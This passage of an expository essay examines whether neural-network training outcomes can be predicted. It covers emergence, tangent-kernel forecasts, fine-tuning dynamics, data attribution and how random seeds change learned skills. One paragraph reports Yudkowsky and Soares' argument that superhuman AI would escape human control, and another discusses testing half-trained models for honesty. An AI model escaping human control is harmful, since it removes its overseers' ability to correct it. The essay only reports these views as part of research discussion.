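The philosopher Vladimír Havlík makes the strongest claim of this kind in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), where he writes that it is very difficult and "probably impossible" to predict before training which abilities a model will have. He argues that nobody can derive them from a description of the individual neurons, since each does only simple arithmetic, or from the data, since a model may miss patterns or find ones that people have overlooked. He compares a network to a cellular automaton and, applying Bedau's idea, concludes that the only way to discover what a model will be able to do is to train it.

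Havlík's comparison of network training to the Game of Life assumes what it needs to prove. People have built working computers out of patterns in the Game of Life, which makes it possible to prove that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary pattern will die out. Havlík offers no such proof for training a network on text. Even in the Game of Life, particular patterns can still be predictable, as the glider is. He also describes conventional programs as fully predictable, in contrast to networks, but the Game of Life is itself a conventional program of a few lines.

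Predictions can also be based on the training task, not just on individual neurons or raw data. McCoy and colleagues, for example, used the training task to correctly predict which kinds of problem would be harder for GPT-4.

### Predictable averages

The logistic map shows that sensitivity and irreducibility are different obstacles to prediction. With r = 4, the map is sensitive to its starting value but has an exact solution. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Anyone who knows the starting value exactly can calculate step fifty without calculating the steps before it. The angle θ doubles at every step, and so does any error in it, which soon makes the formula useless for a roughly measured population.

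The formula also gives long-run averages. From almost any starting value, the map spends a third of its steps below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Two sequences that start close together soon become unrelated step by step, but these proportions are almost certain to be the same for both.

Similarly, nobody can follow the molecules in a litre of air, but an engineer can calculate the pressure from the temperature and the volume. Fluid dynamics requires quantities such as total mass and pressure, but not the position of every molecule. Krakauer and colleagues think the word "emergence" should be kept for cases like these, where a system allows a new and simpler description that predicts what it will do. They read Anderson's "different" as referring to the new large-scale quantities and the laws that connect them.

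Two respectable definitions of emergence are nearly opposite. Bedau's applies when there is no shortcut for predicting a system's behavior from its small-scale rules, while Krakauer and colleagues require a shortcut at a higher level. A system can satisfy both. But someone who calls a model's abilities "emergent" might mean that nobody could have predicted them, or that there is now an easy way to predict them, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

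Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical about most claims that language models have emergent abilities. They think such a claim requires someone to look inside the model and find simplified internal variables that explain the behaviour without reference to every weight. It is not enough that the ability is surprising or that developers did not train the model for it. They consider the Othello network a possible case, but object that its internal board may be less compact than it first seemed, and that the evidence that the network uses it is weak. The first objection is fair, but the second seems too harsh, given what happened when Li and colleagues altered discs on that board.

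They also explain why a network might have no simple higher-level description. The molecules of a gas are nearly identical and follow the same laws, so averaging over them loses little that matters. Training, by contrast, adjusts each weight individually to fit a complicated world. In the extreme case, a model could match the details of its data one by one, and then nothing simpler than the full list of weights would describe it.

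Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reject the gas analogy on similar grounds. They are writing about brains, where each cell may be unique and carry the effects of events since birth, whereas the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. This is a good objection to using averages to find out what a particular system knows, but it doesn't show that the averages are unpredictable. Wolfram himself accepts that irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, and he cites the smooth error curves of large training runs as a likely example. Researchers who hope for a predictive theory of training start from such regularities.

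Predicting averages may still require some simulation. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, tested this on the Game of Life. Simple models of its large-scale behaviour predicted well only after he fitted them to simulation data. A model he built from the rule for single cells failed. Something similar could be true of networks. Engineers would then forecast a large training run from the results of smaller ones rather than from the update formula.

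Knowing an average also leaves most questions about what a model knows unanswered. Just as the temperature of a gas doesn't show where any molecule is, a correct forecast of a model's average loss over trillions of tokens doesn't show whether the model has learned who Colin's aunts are, or how it encodes the answer.

### The recipe and the result

Lillicrap and Kording think the training procedure is the best available explanation of a network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain as simply how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. They propose understanding networks through the objective, the learning rule and the architecture, and they think neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

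The argument is about compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, though people have tried for centuries. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No short principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from the world, and a description short enough for a person to grasp would leave most of it out.

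But the compact explanation leaves out the training data. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises this objection, asking whether scientists would have to include an entire dataset of photographs in their account of how vision works. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a way people would understand, and they treat it as a separate part of the description. The learning rule for DeepSeek's larger V4 model would fit on a page, while the model's training text would fill roughly 250 million full-length books.

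The training procedure and a rough description of the data allow some predictions about capabilities. If a network of a standard type trained successfully on a million labelled photographs, we can be fairly confident that it recognises the things named in the labels. Without any description of the data, we couldn't say whether it recognises balloons or tumours. Even with one, we couldn't tell from the training procedure which internal representation the network uses.

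Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same facts but emphasise what engineers don't know. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would by default escape human control. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that the readable code is the machinery that grows the AI, not the AI itself. Some engineers hear the claim that nobody understands AI as an insult to their knowledge of the growing process. They do have that knowledge, but it doesn't extend to the trillions of numbers that the process produced.

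*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also from the supplement, contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they put each one there for a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare an AI to a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The laws of physics fully account for how it moves, but someone who wants to know how it works needs to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Explaining an AI in terms of weights and gradients is similarly at the wrong level.

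The two pairs agree more than their emphasis suggests. Lillicrap and Kording say that people understand trained networks far less deeply than they understand the code that trains them. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence is probably understandable in principle, so they are describing present ignorance, not a permanent limit. The pairs disagree about which kind of understanding matters. An engineer needs the training procedure to build another network or a better one, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular model needs to know about that model, and knowing how it was trained is a poor substitute.

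Yudkowsky and Soares also estimate that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has produced less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had of their machine. They admit that they didn't calculate this figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Their best example shows how researchers can learn things about a model that its training procedure doesn't reveal. Many language models used to treat 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had another AI summarise the results in English.

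When the researchers asked the model to compare 9.11 and 9.9, some of the strongest activity was at positions associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. The learning rule and the loss contain nothing about the Bible, and even someone who knew the training text included it would have had little reason to expect it to cause mistakes in arithmetic.

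## What does one update change, and how far ahead can its effect be predicted?

An update on one training example also changes the network's outputs for other inputs, because the network uses the same weights for every input. For one small update, we can calculate these changes in advance from the gradients at the current weights. Over many updates the calculation becomes less accurate, at a rate that depends mainly on how much the network's internal features change.

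### The one-step formula

Suppose a model has no hidden units, takes a pair of numbers as input, and outputs f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The loss is half the squared error. On the training example x = (1, 0), the output is too low by 1, so the error signal e (target minus output) is 1. Gradient descent adds η × e × x to the weights, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.1 and w₂ stays the same.

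The output at another input, x′ = (0.6, 0.8), therefore rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The update didn't depend on the right answer at x′, so this change may make the output there more or less accurate. The output at (0, 1) doesn't change.

The same reasoning works for any network. The update changes each weight by η × e × (the slope of f(x) for that weight). To find the effect at x′, multiply each weight's change by the slope of f(x′) for that weight, and add up the results:

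change in f(x′) ≈ η × K(x′, x) × e

K(x′, x) is the tangent kernel. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the slope at x′ times the slope at x. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when an update on one leaves the other alone, and negative when raising one lowers the other. In the linear model the slopes are just the inputs, so K = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the formula is exact. (This is the version for plain gradient descent. With Adam, each product in the sum has to be scaled by that weight's step length.)

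The formula is only approximate for networks with hidden units. In the two-weight network, which starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the output for x = 1 is ab. Its slope with respect to a is b, and its slope with respect to b is a, so K = a² + b² = 0.26. The error is 0.95, and the formula predicts a rise of 0.1 × 0.26 × 0.95 = 0.0247. The actual rise is 0.0252. The difference of 0.0005 comes from both weights changing at once. It is proportional to η², so a learning rate ten times smaller would make it a hundred times smaller.

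The forecast is good for one step, but K depends on the weights and grows from 0.26 to about 2.01 over the whole run. If we hold K at 0.26, the error should shrink by 2.6% per update, which gives an output of 0.27 after ten updates and 0.44 after twenty. The real outputs are 0.42 and 0.86. The predicted output takes 147 updates to reach 0.98, while the real one takes about thirty. We could fix this by recalculating K after every update, but that requires the new weights, so we would be running the training.

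### Lazy and rich training

If the same network instead starts at a = 10 and b = 0.005, with η = 0.001, the product is still 0.05, but K only rises from 100.00 to 100.02 during training. Holding K fixed, we predict, this time correctly, that the error will shrink by a tenth per update and that the output will be 0.96 after thirty updates.

Both runs end with ab = 1, so the two networks compute the same function. They differ in the hidden unit, which computes a·x. In the earlier run a more than doubled. In this run it moves only from 10 to 10.0005, so the hidden unit responds to each input almost exactly as it did before training, and nearly all of the change in ab comes from b.

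Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second kind rich. In lazy training, the internal features barely change and K stays nearly fixed. With many training examples, K is a table with one entry for each pair of examples. After n updates on the full dataset, the starting errors e₀ become (I − ηK)ⁿe₀, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. K and the starting errors are therefore enough to forecast the whole run, including the outputs on new inputs. In rich training, the network learns new features, K changes with them, and this forecast fails, though other methods may still work.

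Simon and colleagues explain that very wide networks become lazy if engineers scale the starting weights in the usual way: each weight needs to move only slightly, because many small changes add up in the output. With a different scaling, equally wide networks learn features.

They also reproduce an experiment in which the scale of a network's output alone determines whether it develops internal features that match the source of its data. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, the hidden weights had to grow a lot, and they clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell while the hidden weights hardly moved.

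The theory of lazy training makes successful predictions, but it applies where internal representations change least. Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how much data real networks need, because real networks learn useful features. The Othello network learned such features, since a probe could read the board far better after training than before, and a theory that holds features fixed could not have predicted that improvement.

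The one-step formula may suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, because the model has already learned most of its features by then. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear in the weights. If so, the formula should stay useful over more updates.

### One update to a language model

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the formula to language models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the model trains on the text x, the change in the log-probabilities after another text x′ is

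change in log p(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

G is the error signal. Its entry for each token is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if that token came next. Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. Then G is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and because of the minus sign the update pushes the second score up and the others down, the first most of all. K is now a table that gives how much a push on each token's score at x changes each token's score at x′. Because probabilities must add up to 1, A subtracts the average change, so raising every score equally has no effect.

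Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tests the formula on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One update on a picture of a 4, with a deliberately large learning rate, made the network more likely to answer "4" for that picture and for a picture of a 9, but had almost no effect on its answer for a 0. K was large for the 4 and the 9, which look alike to people, although nobody had told the network which digits look alike.

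These side effects built up over further updates until the network's answers showed clear pairs of confusable digits, then faded as training converged. The size of K changed a great deal in this experiment, but after roughly the first thirty passes through the data, the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly stable. A stable ranking is a weaker condition than lazy training, but it is enough to predict which inputs an update will affect most, though not by exactly how much.

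The formula also explains why a network can, for a while, give a better answer for a mislabelled point than its training label, then lose that answer with more training. Ren trained a small network on artificial points from three overlapping clusters, some of them labelled with the wrong cluster. The network's prediction for a mislabelled point first moved towards the correct cluster, then turned towards the wrong label. Early in training, updates on neighbouring points have the most effect because K is large between neighbours. Most neighbours have the right label, so these updates move the prediction towards the correct cluster. As the network fits the neighbours, their errors shrink, and the point's own error then has the larger effect.

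Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same kind of influence strengthens some hallucinations in language models. After fine-tuning on an answer to question B, a model may use facts or phrases from that answer when it answers question A. They call this explanation hypothetical, which seems right, since a false answer can have several causes.

Ren and Sutherland's other main result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning on pairs of answers that is meant to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If DPO runs for too long on answers the model did not write itself, both answers can become less likely. They call their explanation for this the squeezing effect.

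Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and we push the third one down with a single large step (η = 1, applied directly to the scores). The softmax gradient raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first rises by 0.90 and the second by only 0.09. The new probabilities are about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The second answer has lost about half its probability even though its score rose. If people preferred that answer, DPO's upward push has to make up the loss before it can raise the answer's probability overall.

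*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text. It traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. The loss on pairs with easy negatives is small, but training can still push the probability of these answers down too strongly, so the problem can't be seen from the loss alone.

### Forgetting

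Training a model on something new often makes it worse at things it learned earlier. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) apply the one-step formula to this problem, one token at a time. They estimate K from the model's internal activity and its readout, the last table of weights, which turns that activity into token scores. This avoids calculating a gradient for every weight, but it ignores some of the ways one update affects another output.

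The first experiment tested whether the estimates could identify useful training examples. After fine-tuning on the 5% of a set of school maths problems that the formula rated most helpful, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, solved 63.6% of test problems, compared with 61.0% after fine-tuning on a random 5%. For Llama 3.2-3B, the figures were 31.3% and 29.5%. The formula does contain information about what the model will learn, but these gains are small.

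Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forgetting, in which updates damage an old ability. In a collision, most of the damage comes from a few updates in which the model is confident of one token and the training text contains another. They measure this conflict by the sum of the squared entries of G, which they call energy. If the model gives 98% probability to one token and 1% to the token in the text, the energy is about 1.94, close to the maximum of 2.

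Erosion happens when many updates each do a little damage in the same direction. Suppose a model should answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and we fine-tune it on maths solutions that begin "To solve this". Each update makes that opening slightly more likely everywhere, including after a multiple-choice question, and eventually the model stops answering with letters.

If this account is right, the two problems need different remedies, and in the experiments they did. Skipping tokens with energy above 1.5 or 1.8 protected the models' general abilities and changed their maths scores by at most 2.6 percentage points, but it did almost nothing to preserve the total probability on the four answer letters. Teaching the maths in a different response format from the one used for multiple-choice questions did help with that. The models still learned the maths and largely kept the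 old behaviour. A stricter energy limit of 1.0 badly reduced what the models learned, because ordinary informative tokens also have energies around that level.

Long training also changes K. Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical abstracts and measured how strongly error signals from other tasks passed through the readout to the rest of the network. This transmission fell steadily for maths, programming and general questions, and later versions of the model learned those tasks more slowly. Neither happened for medical text. Restoring the readout to its original values recovered part of the lost speed, and it helped most where transmission had fallen furthest (a rank correlation of 0.83). So even if fine-tuning is nearly linear over a short run, a forecast that holds K fixed eventually becomes inaccurate.

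### What if one example had been missing?

The one-step formula predicts the immediate effect of an update. Data attribution means estimating how the finished model would differ if a particular example had not been in the training data. This is harder because removing an example changes the weights at one step, and therefore every gradient after it.

The classical tool is the influence function, which statisticians used long before deep learning. Every training example starts with an importance of 1, and lowering it to 0 removes the example. The example's influence on an output is the slope of that output with respect to the example's importance. Removing the example should change the output by about minus that slope, and removing a group of examples should change it by about minus the sum of their slopes.

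For simple models such as linear regression, statisticians have a formula for the slope, and its predictions are almost perfect. That formula doesn't apply to deep networks, so researchers approximated the slope, usually from the shape of the loss around the final weights. Koh and Liang's calculation with the altered image was an early attempt. These approximations could find influential training examples but predicted the results of retraining poorly.

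Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the slope exactly. They run the training, then backpropagate through its updates, from last to first, just as ordinary backpropagation goes through layers. At each update, they use the chain rule to find how a small change in the importance of each example in that batch would have affected the final output. The result is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the entire training run.

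To test it, they removed a random 1% of the data, retrained the network, and compared its loss on a test example with the predicted loss. They repeated this for many random subsets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all the retrained networks correctly by loss.) For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a slope describes only small changes.

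Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with ten seeds on CIFAR-10. The average correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. When they fine-tuned a language model of 92 million weights on short stories, the average was above 0.99 at both removal levels. The two experiments differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results fit the idea that fine-tuning is closer to linear than training from scratch.

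These high correlations come from training that was made suitable for prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed, because two runs on identical data can produce different models, and no method could attribute that difference to the data. They also need training to be smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's importance should roughly double its effect. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, so researchers have to modify them or start the analysis a few hundred updates into the run.

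Computation is another limit. Every output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 outputs with 50 passes by measuring well-chosen combinations of outputs. With 1% of the data removed, their best method reached a correlation of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45 and 0.55.

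*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates a training example's influence without retracing the training run. It starts from the trained weights and makes many small, noisy updates, with a restoring force that keeps the weights near where they started. Along the way, it records the loss on the example and the output of interest. If the two tend to rise and fall together, training more on that example would probably lower both. The estimated influence is the negative of their covariance, which measures how much they vary together.

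As *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains, this avoids inverting the Hessian, the most awkward step in the classical method. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. But the samples come only from the neighbourhood of the finished model, so they carry no direct information about the order in which the model saw its data. A metagradient takes that order into account.

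All these methods need a finished model, and the most accurate one also needs the complete record of the model's training. They can predict how a slightly different run would have ended, which helps trace where a piece of knowledge came from. Finding out what a planned run will produce still requires doing the run.

### Forecasting the next updates

A forecast made during training might use the weights' recent movement, since a weight that has been rising may keep rising. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested how well this works in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in six ways each, saving the weights after every pass through the data. They also used public training records of the Pythia language models, taken every 1,000 updates. In both cases, they forecast the weights' movement over the next five intervals from the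 last five recorded changes.

The simplest measure was how often a weight's latest movement had the same direction as its movement over the next five intervals. By chance, the two would agree half the time. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, agreement for the main weight tables soon fell below half and stayed there, so these weights were slightly more likely to reverse direction than to continue.

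The main tables as a whole were not predictable even with more elaborate forecasts based on patterns across groups of weights. In about 6% of the measurements, though, small groups were much more predictable than the rest. Wang and colleagues call these groups predictable pockets. Most were temporary, and different groups became predictable at different times. Biases (constants added to a unit's input) and the numbers that rescale signals between layers were easier to forecast, with higher directional agreement than the main tables in 29 of 32 comparisons, but they are a tiny part of a network.

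Five intervals in Pythia cover 5,000 updates, so these results don't rule out good forecasts over shorter periods. A model's outputs may also be predictable when its individual weights are not, since many combinations of weights compute the same function. Still, the results suggest that extending the recent path of the weights in a straight line is unlikely to replace much of training.

Prediction also seems to get harder as training goes on. In *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) tried to train small transformers (the type of network used for language models) on a shape-classification task by having each layer predict the gradient it was about to receive. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was about 0.99 at the start and between 0.2 and 0.5 once the loss had converged.

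This is a side result from one small task, and another predictor might have done better. Howell plausibly attributes it to the gradients becoming noisier and less structured as the loss falls. Early in training, most examples produce similar corrections. After the network has made those corrections, the remaining gradient depends much more on which examples are in the batch.

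## Does the same rule on the same data produce the same knowledge twice?

Ilyas and Engstrom made their predictions for a fixed seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The seed contains no information about the world. If it affects what a model knows, the learning rule, architecture and dataset together don't fully determine that knowledge.

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on accidents like these and not only on the training set-up. It matters because large training runs are so expensive to repeat that researchers usually have only one to study. A skill or internal mechanism they find in the model might come from the set-up, or it might be peculiar to that run.

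*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) considers how path dependence would affect alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. If training is highly path-dependent, the structures a network learns early tend to survive. A developer could then test a half-trained model for honesty, for example, and expect the result to hold for the finished one. But two labs using slightly different procedures might produce models with different aims. If path dependence is low, the labs would get similar models, but a mechanism that forms late in training could replace what the early test found.

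Hebbar and Hubinger took no position on which case is closer to the truth. They also pointed out that consistency within a run and consistency between runs are separate, and that more of one need not mean less of the other. A reader of the post replied that the answer probably varies between training processes, and later experiments support this.

### Copies that differ in one weight

A new seed changes every starting weight and the whole order of the data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller changes in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs to a chosen point, then copied it and slightly altered the copy's weights. Both versions finished training on the same batches in the same order, with no other source of randomness, so any difference at the end came from that alteration.

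One of their measures was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on a straight line between two sets of weights, w and w′:

barrier = the largest value of L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′), for α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, the mixed network's weights are the average of the two networks' weights. If the mixtures at every α perform as well as the original networks, the barrier is zero and the two runs ended in the same low-loss region.

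In the two-weight network, gradient descent ended near (1.06, 0.94) and the sign-based rule near (1.22, 0.82). At their midpoint, (1.14, 0.88), the product of the weights is almost exactly 1, so the barrier is practically zero. The midpoint between (1.06, 0.94) and its mirror image, (−1.06, −0.94), is (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5. But the mirror-image networks compute the same function, so a barrier alone doesn't prove that two runs learned different things.

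Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight in the image classifier at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes as large as about 10% of the scale of the starting weights produced a barrier.

The altered copies reached about the same accuracy as the originals, but they seem to differ in more than the order of their units. Unit order is the most common harmless difference between networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves the weights a long way but leaves the function unchanged. The researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could, and the barriers did not shrink, though a better matching method might still reduce them. Copies with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity. In the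 image classifiers, averaging the outputs of two less similar copies gave better accuracy, which suggests that the copies were making different mistakes.

This training was not chaotic in the strict sense, although the title refers to chaos theory. A tiny difference grows exponentially in the logistic map, but neither the distance between the two copies' weights nor the barrier grew that way. The logistic map also stays equally sensitive throughout, whereas these networks were very sensitive only at the beginning, so Stein and Raidl's comparison with chaos fits the first moments of training much better than the rest.

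The learning rule and its settings affected how much a small change mattered. Larger batches and a longer warm-up (the period at the start when engineers keep the steps small) made training more stable. Adam made it less stable than plain gradient descent did. A wide, shallow network was the most stable of the alternatives tested, but early changes produced barriers even when the researchers combined it with a long warm-up.

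Pretrained networks were far more stable than networks with random weights, which is reassuring for anyone who fine-tunes a model only once. But more pretraining did not always help. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, with 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million pretraining updates. On two tasks of judging whether one text supports or answers another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with more than a billion weights, on maths problems. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model too closely to its original data and leave it brittle, but did not test this.

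### What repeated runs have in common

The best evidence for consistency comes from complete training runs of the Pythia language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, bringing the total to ten runs at each size, including the originals. All the runs used the same text collection and settings, but the starting weights and the make-up of the batches varied.

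Most runs of a given size ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through similar phases at about the same time. Probes that read grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal activity, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places, also reached similar scores across seeds. Because the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, these scores show that every run learned the same information, but not that every run encoded it in the same way.

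Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size. Their loss spiked during training and they scored worse at the end. Statistics of their weights had become unusual long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to forecast final scores reliably from these statistics, which limits their use for mid-training checks.

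Runs with similar accuracy also disagreed on many individual answers, so two runs can get the same score while knowing the answers to partly different questions. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, it was about 0.5. That means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions on a test where they would agree a quarter of the time by chance.

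Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found where the runs disagree. They took five runs at each of the same five sizes and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed. For about the first 16 updates, every model gave nearly equal probability to every token. By update 256, the runs were very similar because they had all learned how common each word is.

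Between updates 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context, and the runs became much less alike. The loss fell throughout this period, so each model was still getting better at predicting text. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest hardly did.

At the end of training, the runs agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), and on rare tokens they differed more than they had before training. They agreed before training because untrained models give every token about the same probability. Much of what people would call knowledge depends on content words, where the runs varied most.

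### Skills that some runs never learn

Differences in next-token probabilities can be a matter of degree, but some runs acquire a skill that others never do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group.

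This can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 95%, and the chance of success at three increasing sizes is 30%, 45% and 60%. The average score rises steadily, from 32% to 45.5% to 59%. But someone who trains one model at each size could easily get 5%, 5% and 95%, and conclude that the skill appears only at the largest size. With other seeds, the jump might come earlier or not at all.

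The measurements followed this pattern, with the most common score jumping at a certain size while the proportion of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. There was also a real minimum size, smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded. Models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and high-scoring runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers.

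Zhao and colleagues did not have the resources to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models, replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, and continued training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the runs of the version with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near 0%, mostly because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 runs of the version with 1.5 billion weights scored around the guessing level or above.

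The same split appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, so it was not caused by marking answers as simply right or wrong. The training loss, however, formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a developer who looked only at that loss would have seen no sign that the runs fell into two groups.

The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. Its 80 runs shared the same pretraining and differed only in the replaced layers, and the low group lacked a way of presenting answers more than it lacked knowledge of the subjects. The experiment shows that runs can split into groups in a language model of useful size, but not how often this happens when developers train such a model from scratch.

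### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such differences inside the Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of the five sizes. In one task, the model saw a string of digits, then the same string again without its last digit, and had to supply that digit. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The skill appeared at a different time in each run, though earlier on average in larger models.

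It also appeared suddenly. The probability of the right digit stayed very low for much of the run, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. To explain this, the researchers examined attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head has a pattern, a table of how much each position draws from each earlier position. Before the jump, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. After it, one head attended to the previous token and another attended to the place in the first string that should be copied.

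The researchers then ran the digits through the first saved model that could do the task and recorded its attention patterns. They ran the same digits through the model saved just before it, usually 1,000 updates earlier, and substituted the recorded patterns in selected heads. Everything else came from the earlier model, including the information that the heads passed on. With the patterns of the 16 most influential heads replaced, the earlier model gave the right answer a much higher probability, close to that of the later model. Replacing fewer heads helped less, so the skill depended on several heads together.

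The earlier model could therefore already do most of the computation the task required, but it had not yet learned which parts of the text to attend to. The transplant supplied a large part of the solution, because a model that had solved the task produced the patterns for that exact text. This doesn't show that the earlier model was about to find those patterns by itself, and some small models never did.

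An experiment on an artificial task supports the same explanation. A small transformer had to compute each of 16 output bits from three particular input bits. Normally its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly each time the model learned which inputs one of the outputs depended on. The order in which it learned them varied between seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task almost immediately. They suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This would explain why larger models succeed more reliably.

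The perfect record at 410 million weights comes from only one string of digits. When the researchers tried several examples of the copying task, only seven of the ten models could do them all. Another task was to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people. Researchers had earlier mapped a mechanism for this in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, but Baherwani and colleagues report that most seeds at about that scale often lack the skill. A mechanism traced in one model may therefore be missing from models that differ only in their random seed.

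All these models have fewer than a billion weights, and the skills are elementary. A much larger model would probably learn to copy a string of digits with any seed. The seed may still affect whether it learns skills that are as hard for it as copying was for the smallest Pythia models, but nobody has trained enough models that large to find out.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

In the experiments on addition and copying, the runs that failed had not learned the skill. Runs can also differ because they learned different rules that all fit the training data. Zhao and colleagues studied this with small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?"

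All the question examples in the training data fitted two rules. The correct rule for English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the simpler one produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The remaining sentences in the training data gave indirect hints, since some had a structure that tends to encourage the correct rule and others had a structure that encourages the simpler one.

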